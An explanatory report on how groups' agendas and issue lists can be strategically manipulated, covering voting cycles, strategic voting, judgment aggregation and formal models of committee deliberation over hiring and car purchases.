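# Strategic Manipulation of Agendas in Group Deliberation

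## What is an agenda, and how can it be manipulated?

An agenda, in the broadest sense, is the set of options or questions a group takes up for decision. Much of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgments into one decision, takes this set as fixed and looks for a good way to combine the members' opinions about it. In practice, someone has to settle the agenda before anyone votes. Members or officials manipulate it when they shape it to lead the group to the outcome they want.

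The political scientist William Riker, who made the subject a field of its own, thought much of politics happened at this earlier stage. In a passage at the start of *An Intellectual Odyssey*, he described the things people talk about as possible subjects for decision as a "misty swamp", from which politicians form the smaller set of issues that a body actually considers.

### What the word covers

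In this literature, "agenda" can mean the options a group votes on and their order, the considerations that count in the choice, or the factual questions the group votes on. For example, a town council that is buying buses has to settle which buses will be on the ballot, and in what order. Its members may disagree about whether fuel use should count in the choice, and they may also have to vote on factual questions, such as whether fuel prices will rise.

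The disagreement over fuel use is about issues, the respects in which the members compare the options. *Questions as cognitive filters* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interrogative agenda" for the set of issues that one member considers relevant to the decision. A plainer name is "issue list". The list works as a filter, because two options that differ only on unlisted issues look the same to that member. Two people on a hiring committee can agree about how good a candidate's references are and still disagree about whether references matter. The group needs a way to merge its members' lists. It might keep the issues named by every member (the shared list), by at least one member (the pooled list) or by more than half (the majority list).

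In voting theory, an agenda is usually a set of options and the order in which a group considers them. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, calls the options the agenda's content and their order its structure. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that keeping the status quo is nearly always an option, even if nobody proposes it. A parliament considering a single bill therefore has two options.

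The fuel-price question belongs to judgment aggregation, the branch of social choice theory that deals with yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions. Here the agenda is a set of propositions and their negations. For example, a court may have to judge whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable. Unlike options on a ballot, several propositions can be true together, and accepting some of them can commit the group to accepting another. A manipulator can use these logical connections as an additional way to influence the outcome.

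### Changing the content or the description

The most direct way to manipulate an agenda is to add or remove an item. Under plurality rule, the option with the most first-place votes wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which 34% of voters rank x first, y second and z last; 33% rank y first, z second and x last; and 33% rank z first, y second and x last. With all three on the ballot, x wins with 34%. If z is removed, the last group votes for y, which beats x by 66% to 34%. Someone who wants x to win therefore has a reason to keep z on the ballot, even though z has no chance of winning.

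Agendas made up of propositions can also be manipulated. Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members think they won't. The chair replaces that proposition with two others, that the economy will grow and that growth implies inflation. A different majority accepts each one, and together they entail that prices will rise.

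A manipulator can also keep the same subject but divide it into different propositions. Dietrich calls two agendas equivalent when they settle exactly the same propositions. For example, a group could vote on whether it is sunny and then on whether it is warm, or on each of the four combinations of sun and warmth. A complete and consistent set of answers to either agenda settles the same facts, so the two agendas frame essentially the same decision problem. Some rules for combining judgments still give different results depending on which agenda the group uses.

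Bundling is a cruder device that merges several issues into one. Suppose one of three councillors believes both that the old bridge is unsafe and that the town can afford a new one, another believes only the first claim, and the third believes only the second. In separate votes, both claims pass two to one. A single vote on the two claims together fails two to one, and the record won't show which half each opponent doubted. The textbook *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) treats such bundling attacks as a form of manipulation in their own right. Studying them requires a model of the agenda-setting stage, which the standard theory lacks.

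### Order and the majority cycle

The order of votes is harder to exploit. Vannucci notes that if a group's preferences are transitive, meaning that a group which prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, then the group's best option wins in any voting order. Changing the order can help a manipulator only when the group's preferences are not transitive. Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority preferences can be intransitive even when every voter's own preferences are transitive.

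Three voters and three options are enough:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | y | z |
| Voter 2 | y | z | x |
| Voter 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. Each of these preferences has a two-to-one majority. Together they form a majority cycle, in which no option beats both of the others.

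Suppose the group votes in pairs, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining option. If x meets y first, x wins and then loses to z. If y meets z first, y wins and then loses to x. If z meets x first, z wins and then loses to y. In each case the option that enters last wins, so a chair who sets the order can get any of the three. Miller explains that this happens generally because a late entrant has fewer rivals to defeat. The political scientist Richard McKelvey's theorem extends the idea to policies that can vary in several dimensions at once.

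Cycles may not be common. Even Riker, who emphasized their importance, conceded that uncontrived ones were "quite rare" (Mackie, 2009, *Strategic voting and agenda control*). But a person who can add options to an agenda may be able to contrive a cycle where none existed.

### Misreporting a vote on a fixed agenda

All of these devices change what the group votes on. In strategic misreporting, the agenda stays the same, but a member casts a vote that does not match their views. Under the definition in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), a voter can manipulate a rule when some untruthful vote would produce a result they prefer to the one from voting truthfully.

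The Borda count offers an easy example. With four options, each ballot gives four points to its first choice, three to its second, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes fifteen voters whose honest ballots give z 52 points and x 51. One of them, whose true ranking is y, x, z, w, submits x, y, w, z instead. This voter prefers x to z, and the change raises x to 52 points and lowers z to 51, so x wins.

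Studying manipulation in judgment aggregation requires an assumption about what members want, because their yes-or-no judgments alone don't show which collective result they would prefer. A common assumption is that members want the group's judgments to differ from their own on as few propositions as possible. This doesn't fit a member who cares whether the defendant goes free but cares very little about the group's view of the contract.

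In Vannucci's terms, voters in the standard model supply only their preferences, and the agenda is a fixed part of the rule. Changing the agenda therefore changes the game itself, unlike casting a false ballot, which is a move within the game.

### Sincere and strategic voting

When a group votes in sequence, its members can vote sincerely or strategically. A sincere voter chooses the option they prefer among those offered at each step, while a strategic voter considers how each vote will affect the final result.

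Miller illustrates the difference with a simplified account of a fight in the US Congress in the 1950s. A bill offered federal aid to the states for education, and an amendment from Representative Powell denied the aid to states with segregated schools. Northern Democrats liked the amended bill best, then the plain bill, then no bill. Southern Democrats preferred the plain bill, then no bill, then the amended bill. Republicans preferred no bill, then the amended bill, then the plain bill. Any two of the blocs made a majority. If x is the amended bill, y the plain bill and z no bill, the three blocs have the same rankings as voters 1, 2 and 3 above.

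Congress voted first on the amendment, which passed, and then on the amended bill, which failed. Sincere voting gives this result because Northern Democrats and Republicans both prefer x to y, and Southern Democrats and Republicans prefer z to x.

Northern Democrats could have done better by reasoning backwards from the final vote, where the amended bill would lose to no bill but the plain bill would beat no bill. The vote on the amendment was therefore in effect a choice between no bill and the plain bill. If Northern Democrats had voted against the amendment, even though they favoured it, they would have got their second choice instead of their third. Miller calls this method "look ahead and reason back"; its technical name is backward induction. It requires voters to know enough about one another's preferences to predict the later votes.

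If everybody reasons this way, the advantage of entering late disappears:

| First vote | Enters last | Sincere winner | Strategic winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | z | z | y |
| y against z | x | x | z |
| z against x | y | y | x |

A chair who wants x should put x last if the voters are sincere and y last if they are strategic, so a chair who misjudges which they are gets the wrong result.

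Two more terms from game theory help predict what people will do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose all three voters vote for x in a final contest against z. Voters 2 and 3 would both prefer z, but neither can change a three-to-nothing result alone, so this is an equilibrium. A weakly dominant strategy is a choice that is never worse than any other, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better. Voting for z is weakly dominant for voter 2, since it makes no difference when the others agree and decides the result when they split. If all three play their weakly dominant strategies, z wins. This is why theorists usually assume that people vote sincerely in the final contest, even if they voted strategically before it.

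### One agenda setter, or a group of them

So far, one person has controlled the agenda. This person, usually called the agenda setter, may be a chair with a vote or an outsider without one; Dietrich's analysis leaves this open. The others only vote on the agenda they are given.

In many committees, every member brings a list of issues, the group merges the lists, and members may revise theirs after hearing what the others have brought. No member controls the result alone, and one member's best list may depend on everyone else's. Manipulation is then a game among equals, so a model of it must let the members choose the agenda. Vannucci builds such a model for options, in which each voter proposes a set of options and also ranks them. The voters either do both at once or propose agendas first and submit rankings afterward. The timing matters to a manipulator because, in the two-stage version,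 voters must guess at the others' rankings when they propose an agenda.

### Why manipulation need not involve a lie

In social choice theory, manipulation means the strategic use of a procedure, often without the deceit that the word suggests in everyday speech. In Dietrich's example, the chair of a central bank's board puts two meaningful propositions to the members, who answer both honestly. The chair may even be acting on a sincere belief that inflation is coming.

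Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for this kind of skill, from a Greek verb for choosing. Jeffrey Tulis quotes his contrast between heresthetic and rhetoric. Rhetoric wins by persuasion, whereas heresthetic wins by arranging the alternatives so that people need not change their minds. Riker still argued, in a line that Mackie quotes, that "Manipulated outcomes are meaningless because they are manipulated".

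Even strategic voting is not always insincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports an argument by Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees that separates sincere from insincere manipulation. Ralph Nader supporters who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election voted strategically, but they did not pretend to want something they opposed, because they truly preferred Gore, their compromise candidate, to George W. Bush.

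Issue lists are a less clear case. A list is a proposal about what the group should consider, and members may propose whatever they like. But it also appears to be a statement of what the member thinks is relevant. A member who leaves off an issue they care about because it favours a candidate they oppose has used the procedure strategically and arguably misled their colleagues.

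## How does the decision depend on which issues members call relevant?

Even if every member of a hiring committee honestly lists the issues they think relevant, and all of them accept the same scores for the candidates, the way the committee merges those lists can determine who gets the job. Conradie and colleagues modelled this merging step, partly because they want to model artificial agents that deliberate, and applied their model to a hiring committee and to a couple buying a car.

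### Where the model comes from

The hiring example first appeared in work on what groups can know. *Group Knowledge in Interrogative Epistemology*, a 2018 chapter by Baltag, Boddy and Smets, starts from the idea that people's questions limit what they can learn. Given new information, a person takes in only the part that bears on their own questions. For example, geographers noticed for centuries that the coasts on the two sides of the Atlantic fit together, but they put it down to coincidence because the fit answered no scientific question of the day.

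In the chapter's hiring committee, Alan is a philosopher and Betty is a logician. Both can read the references, but only Alan can judge the candidates' philosophy and only Betty can judge their logic. The better candidate is the one with the higher total.

| | References | Philosophy | Logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Mary | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 |

If Alan and Betty combined everything they know, they would hire Mary. But Alan doesn't think logic matters for this job, and Betty doesn't think philosophy does, so each disregards what the other reports. They can agree only that John has better references, so he gets the job. Baltag and colleagues call this the "curse of the committee": after a long discussion, the members agree only on what they all knew at the start. This happens even though neither has reasoned badly, because they disagree about which questions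 are worth asking.

The chapter also gives general limits on what a group can come to know together. The lower limit is what is already common knowledge among its members, and the upper limit is what follows from all their knowledge combined. The group reaches the upper limit if every member is interested in all the information the others hold. It stays at the lower limit if nobody has an open question that the others could answer, as with Alan and Betty.

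Boddy (2014), in *Epistemic Issues and Group Knowledge*, had already similarly defined a group's collective knowledge as what its members would know about their common questions if they pooled their knowledge. In both works the questions stay fixed, so Betty cannot persuade Alan that logic matters. That is a large omission if Hoek and Bradley, in *Million dollar questions*, are right that drawing attention to pertinent questions matters as much in deliberation as sharing information. Kroon (2024), in *Knowledge as Issue-Relevant Information*, objects to the chapter's definition of relevance and lets a person add and drop issues, but the logic covers only one person and leaves groups for later work.

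Conradie and colleagues use the same committee, but in their version Alan and Betty may both know every score, including each other's. Alan and Betty then disagree only about which issues are relevant, so sharing information will not end the disagreement. Conradie and colleagues also take no position on who ought to be hired, whereas the chapter treats Mary as the right choice.

### An issue list as a partition

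To keep the example small, Conradie and colleagues reduce the scores to 1 and 0. John scores 1 on references, 1 on philosophy and 0 on logic, so his profile is 110. Mary's is 011. With three issues there are eight possible profiles, from 000 to 111.

A list of issues sorts these profiles into groups called cells. Two profiles are in the same cell if they have the same score on every listed issue. Alan lists references and philosophy, so for him 110 and 111 are in the same cell, because they differ only on logic. The cells form a partition, which means that every profile is in exactly one cell.

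| Issues counted | Cells of the partition |
|---|---|
| Alan's list: references, philosophy | {000, 001} {010, 011} {100, 101} {110, 111} |
| Betty's list: references, logic | {000, 010} {001, 011} {100, 110} {101, 111} |
| Pooled list: all three | eight cells with one profile each |
| Shared list: references | {000, 001, 010, 011} {100, 101, 110, 111} |

The partition for the pooled list comes from one of the two basic ways to combine partitions. Suppose Alan and Betty each draw lines on a sheet of paper to separate the profiles they regard as different, then lay one sheet over the other and keep every line. Two profiles share a cell in the result only if both Alan and Betty put them together, and here no two profiles do.

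The other way is to keep only the lines that appear in both drawings. Two profiles then share a cell if a chain of steps connects them, where each step stays inside one of Alan's cells or one of Betty's. Alan puts 000 with 001, and Betty puts 001 with 011, so all three end up in the same cell. Only the line between good and bad references remains, which gives the partition for the shared list.

Partitions are more general than lists of issues. Eight profiles can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, and only eight of those correspond to such a list. One of the others separates candidates with John's exact profile from everyone else. This generality will matter for the car purchase, where the couple can compromise on questions that don't correspond to a list.

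### The hiring committee under total dominance

Conradie and colleagues first use the total dominance rule, under which a candidate wins only by scoring at least as high on every listed issue and higher on at least one. The three issues give seven lists with something on them:

| Issues counted | John | Mary | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| References (shared list) | 1 | 0 | John |
| Philosophy | 1 | 1 | none (equal) |
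| Logic | 0 | 1 | Mary |
| References, philosophy (Alan's list) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | John |
| References, logic (Betty's list) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | none (each leads on one) |
| Philosophy, logic | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Mary |
| All three (pooled list) | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | none (each leads on one) |

Alan prefers John, and Betty can't choose. If they count only the issue they both listed, John wins. If they count every issue that either of them listed, nobody wins. If they count philosophy and logic, the two issues that only one of them listed, Mary wins.

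The pooled list leads to deadlock because, under total dominance, John can win only if he scores at least as high as Mary on every issue that anyone named. If he did, no member's own list could have counted against him, so pooling can produce a winner only when the members had nothing to disagree about. Conradie and colleagues conclude that pooling fails in every non-trivial case. A committee that uses total dominance and wants to consider every member's issues will usually be unable to decide.

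Some of these results depend on the rounding. John originally scored 10 in philosophy and Mary scored 8. With those scores, Mary would no longer win under total dominance when the issues are philosophy and logic, because each candidate would lead on one, and she would win only if logic were the sole issue. If the committee compared totals, she would win on every list that includes logic, even one that also includes references. The same list can therefore lead to different decisions depending on the scale and the winning rule, so anyone studying the effect of lists has to hold both fixed.

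Missing information can also block a decision. Suppose the committee grades references on a scale of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and Mary's letters never arrive. Conradie and colleagues give such a candidate a separate value, "unknown", which is better than 0 and worse than 1 but can't be compared with 1/3 or 2/3. In their example John's letters earn 2/3, so he and Mary can't be compared on references. Under total dominance, any list that includes references then fails to produce a winner. Alan's list, Betty's list and the shared list all fail, even though John and Mary are equal on philosophy and Mary is ahead on logic. The members can reach a decision only if they stop counting references.

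### Striking issues from each other's lists

No simple merger of Alan's and Betty's lists produces philosophy and logic. To reach that combination, Conradie and colleagues describe a procedure in which each member strikes one issue from the other's list, and the committee then pools what is left. Alan's list has two issues and so does Betty's, which gives four possible results:

| Betty strikes from Alan's list | Alan strikes from Betty's list | Issues left | Winner |
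|---|---|---|---|
| References | References | Philosophy, logic | Mary |
| References | Logic | References, philosophy | John |
| Philosophy | References | References, logic | none |
| Philosophy | Logic | References | John |

If Alan and Betty each strike the issue only the other had listed, they return to the shared list. If Betty accepts Alan's special concern but Alan rejects hers, the outcome is Alan's original list. Mary wins if each keeps the other's special concern and strikes references, the one issue they had in common. If none of the possible results gives a decision, the members start again and strike two issues each, and so on.

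Conradie and colleagues say that the committee will settle on one of the lists that yield a decision, but they give no rule for choosing among them, and three of the four lists yield decisions, with different winners. A strike is also weaker than a veto. In the second row, Betty strikes references from Alan's list, but they return when the two lists are pooled because they are also on her own. Strikes are even weaker in larger committees, because the procedure pools every member's edited version of every other list. If Betty strikes references from Alan's list and a third member strikes philosophy, each issue remains in the other member's version, so Alan's whole list goes through.

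### Choosing a car under the sum rule

In the second example, Alan and Betty are a couple choosing between two used cars. Alan cares about safety, fuel use and parking aid. Betty cares about fuel use, trunk space and top speed. This time they use the sum rule, so the car with the higher total on the relevant issues wins.

| | Safety | Fuel use | Parking aid | Trunk | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
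| Car 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Car 1 wins by two to one on Alan's list, and car 2 wins by two to one on Betty's. Under total dominance, neither Alan nor Betty could have chosen a car, since each car is better on at least one issue they care about. If they keep only the issue they share, fuel use, car 2 wins. If they pool all five issues, car 1 wins by three to two. Both ways of merging the lists now give a decision, but they pick different cars.

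Exactly one of the cars scores on each issue, so an issue works like a vote for that car, and any list with an odd number of issues has a winner. Safety, parking aid and speed are votes for car 1, and fuel use and trunk space are votes for car 2. The pooled list favours car 1 partly because it counts each issue once, however many people care about it. Both partners listed fuel use, so if they added up their separate totals instead, it would count twice and the cars would tie at three each.

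Letting each partner strike one issue from the other's list and pooling the rest would not settle the matter either. Of the nine possible combinations, car 1 would win in four, car 2 would win in two, and the cars would tie in three.

The sum rule also changes Alan's partition, which under total dominance separates two cars if they differ on any issue he listed. Under the sum rule, it separates them only if their totals differ, so a safe but uneconomical car is equivalent for him to an economical but unsafe one, other things being equal. Since he listed three issues, his partition divides all possible cars into four cells, for totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

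Conradie and colleagues prove that one cannot build these partitions from the partitions for single issues. Their argument needs only two issues, say safety and fuel use, and two pairs of cars. In the first pair, one car is safe but uses a lot of fuel, and the other is economical but unsafe. In the second pair, one car is both safe and economical, and the other is neither. The cars in each pair differ on both issues, so knowing only whether they differ on each issue isn't enough to tell the pairs apart. But the totals are equal in the first pair and unequal in the second, so no formula that combines the single-issue partitions can give the right answer for both.

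The cells should be built from yes-or-no questions about the total. For Alan's list, the questions are whether a car scores on none of his issues, on at most one, and on at most two. Together, the answers divide the cars into exactly his four cells.

As a result, merging lists and merging partitions, which were equivalent in the hiring case, now give different results. Overlaying Alan's and Betty's partitions keeps both of their totals. Car 1 then has 2 for Alan and 1 for Betty, car 2 has 1 for Alan and 2 for Betty, and neither wins. Erasing the lines that the two partitions don't share leaves no lines, so every car looks the same. Neither method gives the couple a decision, although merging the lists gave a winner both times. Conradie and colleagues leave for further study the operations that match pooling and sharing under the sum rule.

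The order of the steps can also matter. Suppose the question is whether a car scores on both safety and fuel use. Merging it with the question about safety alone, by erasing the lines they don't share, leaves no lines, and the same happens with each of the other single issues. Overlaying these results still leaves no lines. But overlaying all the single issues first, and then merging the result with the original question, leaves that question unchanged. In mathematical terms, the system of partitions under the sum rule is not distributive. The hiring committee's lists are distributive because they combine in the same way as ordinary sets.

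### What members would accept instead

The shared and pooled lists combine members' views without any interaction between the members. Conradie and colleagues think this is closer to voting than to deliberation, in which people respond to one another and may arrive at something none of them proposed. An earlier paper, *Flexible categorization for auditing using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory* (2022), similarly describes deliberation as members' attempts to change their own lists or one another's, with the outcome judged by the common ground they reach.

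The new model represents these responses with a substitution relation, which records the issues each member would put in place of any given issue. A member who would leave an issue alone counts as replacing it with itself. Conradie and colleagues give two versions for the hiring committee. In the stubborn version, Alan and Betty keep their own issues and would replace any other issue with one of their own. In the accommodating version, each leaves the other's special concern alone and is also willing to replace references with it.

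| | In place of references | In place of philosophy | In place of logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn Alan | references | philosophy | references or philosophy |
| Stubborn Betty | references | references or logic | logic |
| Accommodating Alan | references or logic | philosophy | logic |
| Accommodating Betty | references or philosophy | philosophy | logic |

To find the group's list, each member first revises the other's list. Alan, who is stubborn, revises Betty's list of references and logic. He would accept only references in place of references, and either references or philosophy in place of logic. The revised list keeps only what he would accept in both cases, which is references. Betty's revision of Alan's list also contains only references. The committee pools the two revised lists, considers only references, and hires John.

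Alan, who is accommodating, would accept either references or logic in place of references, but only logic in place of logic, so he revises Betty's list to logic alone. Betty revises Alan's list to philosophy alone. Pooling the revised lists gives philosophy and logic, and Mary gets the job.

This is the same result as when both members struck references. It is odd because each member accommodates the other's special concern, and the committee ends up dropping the one issue both thought relevant. The example shows that attitudes to other people's issues can change a decision even when nobody changes their mind about the candidates, but it doesn't explain why Alan should be stubborn or accommodating. The modeller has to supply the relation, and one version leads to John and the other to Mary. So nobody can use the model to predict what a real committee will decide without first finding out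 what its members would accept.

In the car example, Alan and Betty compromise by agreeing on questions about totals. Alan agrees to ask whether a car scores on at least one of Betty's issues. Betty concedes more, agreeing to ask whether a car scores on none, one or more than one of Alan's. Both cars score on at least one of Betty's issues, so the first question doesn't distinguish them. Car 1 scores on two of Alan's issues and car 2 on only one, so the second question favors car 1, and they buy it. No list of issues corresponds to this compromise, because it considers only whether a car meets a minimum on Betty's issues.

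### Which attitudes the logic can express

Conradie and colleagues then build a formal language for committees of any size. It has one kind of expression for groups of members and another for partitions, along with three relations: which issues a member finds relevant, which members influence which others, and which substitutions each member would make. They ask which general attitudes a formula in this language can express. A formula expresses an attitude if it holds in exactly the committees whose members have that attitude.

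| Attitude | Can the language express it? |
|---|---|
| Intransigence: a member never replaces an issue they find relevant with a different one | Yes |
| Equanimity: a member would exchange any issue they find relevant for any other they find relevant | Yes |
| Indifference: every member would exchange any issue for any other | Yes |
| Following: if a member would make a substitution, so would everyone they influence | Yes |
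| Unanimity: if one member would make a substitution, so would all the others | No |
| Transitivity: a member who would replace x with y, and y with z, would also replace x with z | No |
| Ductility: a member would give up an issue they share with an influential colleague for any issue on that colleague's list | No |

Proofs that the language can't express something use pairs of committees that it can't distinguish in the required way. The proof for unanimity starts with two one-member committees, which are trivially unanimous. It combines them into a committee of two, each of whom would make a substitution that the other would not. In this kind of logic, any formula that holds in both small committees also holds in the combined one. A formula for unanimity would therefore hold in a committee that isn't unanimous, so no such formula exists.

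In the case of transitivity, two members are merged into one. The first would replace x with y and the second would replace y with z, but neither would make both substitutions. The merged member would make both but would not replace x with z. Transitivity is therefore lost, but the formulas that held before the merger still hold.

In the hiring example, Alan is accommodating and would give up references, an issue he shares with Betty, for anything on her list. Betty would do the same for him. If each influences the other, this is exactly ductility. Formulas in the language can describe this particular committee in detail, but none can express the general attitude that gets Mary hired. Conradie and colleagues suggest adding names for individual members and issues, which might remove some of these limits.

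The language also has no terms for outcomes. To find out who gets hired, one works out the group's partition and then compares the candidates separately. "Alan prefers John" means only that John wins on Alan's list, so the model can't represent Alan wanting John hired and choosing his list for that reason. Conradie and colleagues acknowledge that their members don't act strategically, and propose as future work a game in which people choose and revise their lists to get the result they want, with full or partial knowledge of one another.

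## What happens when members choose and revise their lists in order to win?

If Alan wants the couple to buy car 1, he has a reason to leave fuel use off his list, however much he cares about it, because car 1 does worse on fuel use. No published paper appears to have studied the game that Conradie and colleagues proposed as future work in June 2025.

The closest published work is about elections. Barberà and Gerber (2023), in *(Not) Addressing Issues in Electoral Campaigns*, model two candidates who raise some issues and avoid others based on their expected share of the vote. Raising an issue, or replying to the opponent on one, can change which topics come up later. But candidates have to win over voters, while committee members make the decision themselves. The analysis of committees below, up to the published work on weights, is therefore this report's own, and it holds only under the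 assumptions stated.

### The basic game

The group chooses between two options, and every member knows how both score on each of a fixed set of issues. Members are outcome-oriented, so they care only about the final decision. Each wants one option to win and would rather have no decision than the other option. Every member submits a list of issues, and the group merges the lists by a rule it chose beforehand. It then picks the winner by either the sum rule or the total dominance rule. If the merged list is empty, or the options tie on it, there is no decision.

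An issue favours an option if that option scores higher on it. A member's list is partisan if it contains every issue that favours the member's option and none that favours the rival. The partisan list is weakly dominant whether the group uses the shared, pooled or majority list.

The proof relies on a feature common to the three ways of merging. Naming an issue either brings that issue onto the group's list or changes nothing, and it never affects any other issue. Members can therefore consider the issues one at a time. The other lists often settle whether an issue counts, and a member's own choice matters only in these cases:

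| Merging rule | One member decides whether an issue counts when |
|---|---|
| Shared list | everyone else has named it |
| Pooled list | nobody else has named it |
| Majority list | one more name would give it more than half |

In those cases, naming an issue that favours the member's option can't hurt. Under the sum rule, it adds to the option's lead or reduces its deficit. Under total dominance, it may stop the rival from being at least as good on every issue, or give the member's option the one advantage it needs. It can't take a win away from that option, which remains at least as good on every other issue. By the same reasoning, naming an issue that favours the rival can't help.

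So whatever the other members submit, no list does better than the partisan one, and some do worse. A few do equally well. For example, a member can include or leave out an issue on which the options are equal.

Members need to know only which option each issue favours, not one another's lists or even who supports which option. Partial information is therefore a handicap only if members are unsure of the scores.

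A partisan also has no reason to hold an issue back for fear of provoking opponents. With two options and free lists, the opponents will already have named everything that helps them. *Deciding on what to Decide*, by Barberà Sàndez and Gerber, models a setting where that fear is justified. The issues are questions put to a vote, and someone who adds a favourable question may prompt others to add unfavourable ones.

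### What each merging rule produces

Suppose every member submits a partisan list and each option has at least one supporter.

When opposed members all play the dominant strategy, the shared list leads to no decision. Supporters of each option leave out the issues that favour the other, so the only issues that can survive are those on which the options are equal. Every other equilibrium also ends in no decision. Any member can stop the rival option from winning by submitting a partisan list, because every issue left in the shared list will then favour the member's option or neither. In equilibrium nobody gets less than they could guarantee alone, so neither option can win.

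With the pooled list, the group considers every issue that distinguishes the options as long as each option has at least one supporter, because that supporter will name the issues that favor it. The result is the same as if the group had used the full set of issues. The option with the higher total on all issues wins under the sum rule, while under total dominance an option wins only if it is at least as good as the other on every issue.

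The majority list in effect becomes a majority vote on the options. If more than half of the members support car 2, every issue that favours car 2 gets onto the list and no issue that favours car 1 does. Car 2 then wins if at least one issue favours it. If none does, nothing on the list separates the cars, and the group reaches no decision. The group also reaches no decision if its members are evenly split.

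Three housemates choosing between the same two cars show the difference from honest lists:

| | Honest list | Preferred car |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | fuel use, trunk, safety | car 2 |
| Dana | fuel use, trunk, parking aid | car 2 |
| Eve | safety, parking aid, speed | car 1 |

At least two housemates name each issue except speed. Safety and parking aid favour car 1, while fuel use and trunk space favour car 2. The cars therefore tie at two issues each, although two of the three housemates want car 2. If Carl drops safety from his list, car 2 wins by two to one. Eve can't undo this, because she has already named every issue that helps her.

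The majority result is less secure than the other two. If all three housemates named only speed, car 1 would win, and neither Carl nor Dana could change that alone. This is an equilibrium, although Carl and Dana would both be using a weakly dominated list. A unanimous vote for an option that most voters dislike can be an equilibrium in the same way.

The pooled result depends on the stock of issues being fixed. When all five issues are counted, car 1 beats car 2 by three to two. If Betty could split trunk space into volume and ease of loading, and car 2 scored on both, the cars would tie. Alan could respond by splitting safety into braking and crash protection. If the stock isn't fixed, the sum rule favors the member who can split an advantage into more issues.

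### Revising lists in the car example

Suppose Alan and Betty start with their honest lists and take turns to revise them. Alan wants car 1 and Betty wants car 2. They use the sum rule and keep only the issues they share:

| | Alan's list | Betty's list | Issues that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest lists | safety, fuel use, parking aid | fuel use, trunk, speed | fuel use | car 2 |
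| Alan revises | safety, parking aid, speed | fuel use, trunk, speed | speed | car 1 |
| Betty revises | safety, parking aid, speed | fuel use, trunk | none | no decision |

Alan drops the issue that was keeping him from getting the car he wants. He also adds top speed, which he doesn't care about, because Betty has named it and it favours car 1. Betty cares about speed but responds by dropping it. After that, neither can gain from another change.

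If they pool their lists instead, the revisions go as follows:

| | Alan's list | Betty's list | Issues that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest lists | safety, fuel use, parking aid | fuel use, trunk, speed | all five | car 1, 3 to 2 |
| Betty revises | safety, fuel use, parking aid | fuel use, trunk | all but speed | tie, 2 to 2 |
| Alan revises | safety, fuel use, parking aid, speed | fuel use, trunk | all five | car 1, 3 to 2 |

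Betty has no reply, because she has already named both issues that favour car 2. The couple ends up with the same car as under honest lists, but now Alan is the one who insists on speed.

Alan and Betty therefore prefer different merging rules. Alan does better with the pooled list, which gets him car 1, and Betty does better with the shared list, which at least prevents that choice. A couple can disagree about how to combine their lists as well as about which issues count, and the game doesn't determine which rule they use.

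The deadlock under the shared list also depends on both partners preferring no car to the wrong car. Suppose their old car has broken down and each would rather have either replacement than none. Once Alan has switched to safety, parking aid and speed, Betty no longer wants to drop speed, because that would leave them with no car. They buy car 1, and this is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, Alan gives way and they buy car 2. The partisan list is no longer dominant, and the advantage goes to the partner who can convincingly refuse to revise first.

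### Strikes and substitutions in the hiring committee

The hiring committee's two other procedures also change once members want to win. Alan wants John. Betty's own list gives no winner under total dominance with scores of 0 and 1, so we have to assume which candidate she wants. Suppose she wants Mary, as she would if she added the original scores on her two issues, which total 16 for Mary and 10 for John.

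We first consider the striking procedure and treat strikes as final, so nobody gets the job if the remaining issues give no winner. With honest lists, Alan can get John the job by striking logic from Betty's list, because references then stay on her list whatever she strikes from his.

Betty can avoid this by revising her list before the strikes. If she names philosophy and logic, Alan still strikes logic, the only issue that favours Mary, and Betty strikes references, the only one that favours John. That leaves philosophy, on which the candidates are equal, so there is no decision. If Alan struck philosophy instead, Mary would win. Betty's mistake in the honest version was to name an issue that helped the other side, as Alan did with fuel use.

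The result of the substitution procedure depends on whether Alan and Betty are stubborn or accommodating about each other's issues. If they can choose which attitude to adopt, the possible results are:

| | Betty stubborn | Betty accommodating |
|---|---|---|
| Alan stubborn | John | John |
| Alan accommodating | no decision | Mary |

Alan can get John hired by being stubborn, whatever Betty does. The accommodating attitudes that get Mary hired are therefore unstable if Alan chooses his attitude in order to win. Conradie and colleagues suggest reading the substitution relation as a record of which issues each member would treat as negotiable. On that reading, a member who wants to win has a reason to overstate how many issues are non-negotiable.

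### Why three options are harder

With two options, every issue that matters helps one side and hurts the other. With three, the same issue can do either for the same person. Take a member who ranks X first, Y second and Z last, and an issue on which Y scores 1 and the other two score 0. Under the sum rule, the effect of naming it depends on the totals from the other issues:

| Other issues (X, Y, Z) | Winner without the issue | Totals with the issue | Winner with the issue |
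|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Z | 0, 1.5, 1 | Y |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | X | 1, 1.5, 0 | Y |

In the first row the issue keeps the member's worst option from winning, and in the second it keeps their favourite from winning. Under the pooled list, a colleague's choice of issues could produce either row. A member who prefers Y to a deadlock has no list that is best in both cases, so the partisan list has no counterpart here.

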